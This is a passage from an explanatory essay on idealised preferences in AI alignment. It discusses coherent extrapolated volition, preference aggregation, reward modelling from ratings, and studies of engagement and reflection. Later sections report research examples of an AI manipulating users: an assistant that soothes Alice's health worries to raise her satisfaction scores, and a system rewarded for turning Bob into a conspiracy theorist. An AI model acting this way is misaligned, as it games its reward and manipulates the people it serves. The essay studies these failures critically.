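Railton's theory is about what makes something good for Lonnie, whereas CEV is a procedure for deciding what an AI should do, so some objections to ideal-advisor theories don't apply to it. For example, an AI that cured the stranger would be doing something Parfit's traveller wanted, and it doesn't matter that the recovery did nothing for the traveller. For the same reason, CEV is not a measure of welfare. If a man's extrapolated self would sacrifice his career for a rainforest, the AI has some reason to help him do it, even if his life goes worse.

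Because CEV is a method and not a definition, it can also tolerate small errors. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something under a perfect extrapolation, and he thinks this might be precise enough to act on.

Arbital takes a similarly relaxed view of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once and see which the person picks, work out which they would enjoy most, or predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If that prediction depended on how someone explained the circularity, the AI could use one of the other methods. These methods are reasonable for choosing a pizza, but they rely respectively on present preferences, experiences and idealised preferences, and could easily give different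 answers for a choice of career.

Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority. If it did something he disagreed with, he would feel no obligation to change his mind. He therefore doesn't have to explain why Ana would be mistaken to ignore her idealised self, as a theorist of welfare does. But he still has to explain why a machine should act on that self's wishes when the actual Ana objects. He answers that programmers must choose some goal, and should choose one that doesn't impose their own views on everybody else.

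The Arbital account goes further, because it pairs the procedure with a theory on which the right thing to do is what a person's idealised self would want. Anyone who accepts that theory can't treat the AI's extrapolation as a rough guide to some independent fact about what is right. There has to be a definite answer to what the idealised self would want for the AI to approximate, and several of the earlier objections are reasons to doubt that there is one.

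Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about whether one informed self could compare whole lives therefore partly apply here. The AI doesn't need to make anyone live a thousand lives, since it only has to predict what a person would prefer. However, if Ana would choose touring when informed in one way and teaching when informed in another, better predictions won't show which she "really" wants. The AI would record a large spread and leave the choice to her. This works well when she can choose for herself, but is less helpful when the AI has to decide something on everyone's behalf.

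Carlsmith's problem of choosing an idealisation process without arbitrariness or circularity also applies here. Yudkowsky saw that it would be circular for an AI to begin by working out what people would mean by wisdom if they were wiser. It can instead work out what they would mean by it if they knew more, then repeat the process with the resulting selves, but the programmers must still choose the first step. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and he didn't mind as long as each led to a good place to live. But judging whether a place is good requires a standard that the procedure was supposed to provide.

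Working out people's wishes may raise a moral problem that a purely imaginary advisor does not. A sufficiently detailed model of Ana might itself be conscious, in which case the AI would be creating and perhaps deleting people to consult them. Yudkowsky wanted to rule out conscious models, but he worried that this would bias the predictions or make them less accurate.

### Would people's wishes agree?

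An ideal advisor represents one person, whereas an AI acting for humanity has to combine billions of extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky wanted to take account of how strong and clear these wishes are rather than just count votes, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might give way to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where there is no agreement, the AI should do nothing. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the killing and let them choose their own pizza. If the AI found no agreement on anything, the programmers would have to conclude that they had chosen a poor way to extrapolate, or that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

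Yudkowsky expected some agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when two communities each want the other to lose, while wishes for everyone to do well, like Gandhi's, add up.

A commenter in *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, argues that agreement becomes harder the further the AI extrapolates, because people differ most in who they would like to become. The commenter would extrapolate only the wishes people already share. Information can also divide people whose interests differ. In the tram line example, correcting for ignorance increased the gap between renters and homeowners from 8 percentage points to 20.

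Arbital suggests using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" to combine conflicting wishes. Each delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues that matter most to them, so people who care deeply about animals could protect them even if most others were indifferent.

But the bargain depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate would have an equal chance of becoming dictator. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a disastrous flaw in this. Suppose that 99 per cent of delegates would create a world worth 1 unit to everyone, and the remaining 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If talks broke down, an ordinary delegate could expect

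0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe, worth 0, would be better than that. The 1 per cent could therefore demand nearly all the world's resources in return for not creating hell, and the others would do better to agree. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who can't reliably spot such flaws, possibly including himself, isn't clever enough to implement CEV.

### Whose wishes count?

Arbital would extrapolate the volitions of everyone alive when the AI starts, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead. If people would want to include them on reflection, the extrapolation will show this, whereas including them from the start could build in a mistake. Arbital admits that the same argument could justify extrapolating only the programmers, who might also turn out to want everyone else included. Its reply is partly the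 political point that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can object to being left out and withdraw their support.

A commenter on the page doubts that equal weight for every living person is such an obvious point of agreement. A rich woman might want weights based on people's present influence, and a mother of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights are an odd choice if the aim is to avoid a fight over the AI, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

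Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) hope people will accept the procedure before anyone knows the result. Arbital compares people who do so to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. The comparison is weaker than it looks because both scientists believe the electron has one mass, while two people who want different futures have no such reason to think the procedure will prove one of them right.

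A majority might also want something terrible. Arbital imagines that 90 per cent of people, however well informed, would be happy to own conscious artificial beings as slaves. It proposes the following safeguard:

1. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone alive.
2. It then extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to the project, and lets them accept or reject the first result but not edit it.
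3. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated thinking that would ignore other people's wishes if it had unchecked power.
4. If they would reject this result too, the AI shuts down.

This would protect the artificial beings if the contributors cared about them. It would also give a small group a veto over humanity's future, which a fair procedure was meant to avoid.

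### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A superintelligence that misjudged what humanity would want might leave nobody able to correct it, whereas Ana can ignore an economist who misjudges what she would want. Yudkowsky therefore proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that first works out what people would want to replace it with. They might choose a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all.

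This explains why Yudkowsky rejected the apparently more modest idea of an AI that fulfils each person's extrapolated wishes separately. He thought people who began with a collective procedure could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse, because no individual's wishes could change the rules for everyone. In his example, a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into a super-intelligent infant. Yudkowsky thought this would probably be a horrible mistake and did not want to make it permanent.

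Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might look appalling to the judge. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. A judge's horror could mean that the procedure has failed or that it has corrected one of the judge's prejudices. Without a judge, though, a simple programming error could go unnoticed until it was too late.

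### Christiano's hypothetical deliberation

Yudkowsky described CEV in what he called poetic terms, which a programmer could not turn directly into code. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the basic idea as a utility function:

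*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected *U*. The hard part is defining the reflection. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises Christiano's approach, the programmers define a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an imaginary environment in which that person would have enormous resources and spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function the person finally settled on.

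Running this deliberation would take far too much computing power, so the AI would instead have to reason about the outcome, much as a mathematician can prove things about a number too large to write down. The goal would be precisely defined even while the AI was uncertain of its content. But an AI might become powerful before it could reason well about something so abstract, and its early guesses could then do a lot of damage.

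Christiano's method leaves the person free to decide how to become wiser, so the programmers don't have to define "more the people we wished we were". It also starts with one person, which avoids the problem of combining billions of people's wishes, at least initially, but makes the choice of person extremely important. Someone who thinks for centuries in an artificial environment may also come to resemble the man in Yudkowsky's padded cell, or drift, one acceptable step at a time, to values he would have found repellent at the start. Christiano did not think the proposal was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

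### Later views

According to Arbital, CEV is unsuitable for the first advanced AI. It would give the AI an open-ended mission to carry out on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The AI would also first have to learn to understand what people mean, since even a phrase like "know more" is hard to interpret. Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI perform a limited task that reduces the immediate danger. People could agree beforehand to try CEV later with a second AI.

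Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree with Yudkowsky that AI should not simply serve the preferences people reveal now. They object that CEV still makes human wishes, though idealised, the final test. They would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let systems adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. They point out that CEV's clauses about knowing more and thinking faster already presuppose accuracy and competence. Those clauses do not presuppose honesty, because idealised people might approve of some well-meant lies. The shopper whose faith in Bayer makes her headaches go away may be an example. Her ideal advisor might want an AI to tell her that Bayer is stronger than the store's own brand, which Kazeev and Phan would forbid.

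They justify the limits, including honesty, by arguing that these help people achieve almost any goal. This is a good reason for an AI to be honest in general, but it doesn't explain why the AI must be honest in the rare cases where a lie would serve the person's goals better. They also describe the limits as what people want from AI on reflection, which sounds right but appeals to idealised preferences.

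*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It treats CEV as a forerunner of this aim but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Yudkowsky didn't assume complete agreement either, since his AI would leave people alone where their wishes diverged. The paper also focuses less on a single superintelligence than on the many AI systems people already use for different purposes. The larger disagreement is over who decides, because Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to choose the goals an AI helps them pursue. They distinguish guidance that a person has consented to from goals experts impose.

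Under this approach, Ana could authorise her assistant on Monday to hold her to her exercises. The assistant would then be following her own plan rather than a stranger's idea of what is good for her. But on Tuesday evening she might tell it to forget the plan and start the film, and she would be the user just as much as she was on Monday.

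## Which preferences AI systems learn from

How Ana's assistant responds on Tuesday evening depends partly on whose preferences its developers used to train it. In a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

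To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater picks A is

*P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point more than its rival wins about 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores three points more wins about 95 per cent. Developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

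Each answer gets one score for all raters and all times. If a rater sometimes picks the lower-scoring answer, the formula treats this as chance. Sometimes this is right, because tired people click the wrong button. But suppose Ana rates two replies to her request for the film, one that starts it and one that first reminds her of her exercises. She picks the reminder nine times out of ten in the morning and the film nine times out of ten in the evening. If she does half her rating in the morning, each reply wins half the time and they get equal scores, as they would if she had tossed a coin. If she does three-quarters of it in the evening, the film wins 70 per cent of the time and scores about 0.85 points more. The developers would then have sided with Tuesday's Ana only because of when they asked her.

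Circular preferences disappear in the same way. If someone always picks ice cream over pie, pie over cake and cake over ice cream, the best-fitting scores are equal, as if she didn't care which dessert she got.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people's judgements depend on context. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds are identical. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. These experiments did not involve rating AI answers, but there is no obvious reason why raters would be immune to the same effects. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that methods that learn from such ratings usually assume each person has a complete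 ranking of outcomes that doesn't depend on context.

Developers could add the time of day to the reward model's inputs. The model would then give the film one score for the morning and another for the evening, which would describe Ana's preferences better. Developers would still have to decide which score the assistant should act on at eight o'clock, just as an economist who models a person as two selves has to decide which self's preferences have authority.

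Comparison-based training is therefore closest to the present-preference standard, although the preferences usually belong to strangers to the user. Raters typically judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they don't find out whether the advice worked. Developers can move towards informed preferences by giving raters more time, letting them check facts or hiring experts. This would help with an answer about knee braces, but it wouldn't establish how much Ana's evening matters compared with her knee.

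### What people click and what they say they want

Many services learn from what users do instead of asking them to compare answers. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

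A study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read both sets in random order. They described the emotions in each tweet and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Overall, people still wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06). They liked the algorithm's selection less only when the tweets were political (0.18). Twitter's own experiments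 had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so this is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences differ for political tweets, but it doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide to everything people read.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets using that person's survey answers about them. The top ten contained less anger, more happiness and less political hostility, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers point out that users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The pool was small, and the engagement algorithm had selected about half of it. But the result also shows that asking people what they want is only a small step towards idealising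 their preferences. A survey answer is still a present preference, though people may be more reflective when answering than when scrolling.

A platform might learn the wrong lesson from engagement even if it cared only about its users' welfare. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They model a user with two selves, much like Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doer. The thoughtful self, "system 2", decides whether to visit the platform. It gets an average value of *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item there is a probability *q* that it is still interested. The impulsive self, "system 1", carries on to the next item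 with probability *p*, whether or not system 2 has had enough. If the user visits at all, then on average

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when it wants to leave but system 1 keeps scrolling. If the value would be negative, the user stays away. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

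| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that saw visits lengthen from five items to eight could not tell whether it had made its users better or worse off. If it kept making the content harder to put down, visits would get longer until they were worth nothing to the user, who would then abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may be why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts. But content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, and making it somewhat more compelling can then leave users better off, so they don't conclude that platforms should remove everything that appeals to system 1.

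The model has not been fitted to data on real users, and it favours the planner by assumption because it gives no value to system 1's enjoyment. Someone who thinks Ana's pleasure in her film matters would calculate the value differently. The warning about visit length would still hold as long as an item that only system 1 wants is worth less than one that both systems want.

### Asking people to reflect first

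In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to improve people's preferences before training on them. In their main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated character pick apples in an orchard it shared with others, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. Each participant explained their verdicts on a few examples to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. The chatbot guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their reaction. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict that participant's verdicts on new examples.

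The system that used the reflective dialogue had an average accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version given the person's explanations but not the dialogue. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. But a conventional model trained on 30 of a person's own choices did better in the car study, reaching 79 per cent. In the orchard study, the equivalent model reached only 59 per cent, and one trained on everybody's choices together did no better than chance. Participants meant such different things by "respectful" that only one pair relied on the same set of features.

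Participants in this research labelled the test examples themselves after the dialogue, so the researchers did not have to guess what each person's later self would think on reflection. This is a strength, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. In interviews, several participants said the chatbot's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The version without the dialogue therefore had to predict verdicts that the dialogue had helped to form, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The accuracy figures also measure only how well a program can predict people's verdicts after a conversation, not whether those verdicts are wiser than the ones they would have given before it.

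Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to learn people's values, which they distinguish from passing preferences. In one approach they describe, a value is a pattern of attention, meaning what a person looks for when making a choice that matters to them. The approach excludes anything a person wants merely as a means, and is meant to uncover the values behind political slogans. In one study they discuss, a chatbot interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they said they would look for ways for her to consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values to prefer in which situations. In a representative sample,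 89 per cent thought the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

The interviews use real selves, though only a short conversation separates the earlier self from the later one. The wider proposal also relies on counterfactual selves, because Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish real changes of value from manipulation by asking whether people would endorse the change on further deliberation. They criticise other theorists for bringing in outside judgements about what counts as "full information", but their own definition of a value also excludes some of what people want. They acknowledge this and compare their definition to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves without dictating what they say. The comparison is fair up to a point, but in Ana's case the approach might reveal that she cares about both unhurried evenings and an active old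 age, and still leave her to decide which matters more on Tuesday.

Developers also state in writing how they want their models to treat people. An early statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasted values that developers set out explicitly with those that a model picks up implicitly from large-scale human feedback. The company now trains its models with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell with substantial contributions from Joe Carlsmith, who devised the galaxy Joe thought experiment. The constitution appeals to idealised preferences when it discusses dependence on AI: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, a user may want some code without wanting to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. If the user has said they want to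 improve, Claude should take that into account.

The reflective person here is hypothetical, since Claude has to infer what users would endorse on reflection without having them reflect. The document also asks Claude to consider what users want right now, their deeper goals and their long-term flourishing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. It warns against paternalism and suggests relying on widely shared views about what it means to be good for someone, for instance that flattery is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. This resembles Hausman and McPherson's appeal to common knowledge about what makes lives better. On a natural reading, an assistant that followed the document might mention Ana's exercises once and then start the film.

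*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces OpenAI's written framework for how its models should behave. Documents like this let a developer choose a standard openly instead of inheriting whatever its raters preferred. But a model that aims at what users would endorse on reflection can still guess wrong, and it may also influence what they later endorse.

### Preferences that the system helped to form

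Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. So far, her case is like Ana's. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

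A second example shows how an ordinary training objective can reward this kind of influence. At each step, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation algorithms which maximise engagement over time have this kind of objective.

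Developers could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes in them, the system will keep supplying them, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that served his initial preferences might encourage those patterns and stop him from outgrowing them.

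The ratings are not enough to determine which changes are good. If the system had offered Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved, the ratings could be exactly the same, and many people would be glad it had persisted. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system far too cautious. One cautious rule, as Kanwal and Tran describe it, lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. Such a system would probably do nothing most of the time. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help friends whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

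Kanwal and Tran propose letting an AI improve people's wellbeing only within certain constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, is

*D*(path taken; preferences at the end) ≤ *ε*

Here *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the developers will allow. *D* is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The self she actually becomes does the judging, though the AI has to predict her verdict when it chooses how to act. That later self may be no better informed than the earlier one. Her approval may come from the change in her rather than from any benefit, as with Harman's teenager, who will be glad she had her baby. Both Bob the conspiracy theorist and the contented Alice would meet this standard.

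Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. One forbids the AI from worsening factual errors that affect what people want, which would protect Bob. It may not protect Alice, because an assistant could soothe her without telling her anything false. Another limits how far and how fast the AI may move a person's preferences away from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a pupil, lessons with a human tutor. This constraint depends on what Alice would have wanted under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. They have not tested the framework, and they leave the choice of baselines and limits open.

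Even with the right baseline, distance is a poor measure of manipulation, because a good piano teacher may change what a pupil wants far more than a flatterer does. The constraint also compares expected preferences. If developers represented Alice's taste for risk as a number, an AI with an even chance of making her much bolder or much more timid could satisfy the constraint, because the average would not change.

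Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare. The same is true of what people say on reflection if the AI took part in it. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions the user merely accepted. Reflective dialogues and chatbot interviews have the same difficulty, including those designed to uncover people's deeper values. An AI pursuing CEV would have it too if it could change people's wishes while working out what they were.

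One possible check is to tell Alice what the assistant did and ask whether she still approves. If she is appalled to learn that it calmed her fears because this raised her satisfaction scores, her earlier contentment was poor evidence that it had served her well. Lecouteux applied a similar test to Octavia, whose diet might be a problem if she would reject the social pressure behind it once she noticed it. The check is more reliable if someone other than the assistant tells Alice, and if she can also see what she originally asked for and why. But if she has stopped worrying about her health, she may read her old instructions and feel only relief that she no longer lives that way.
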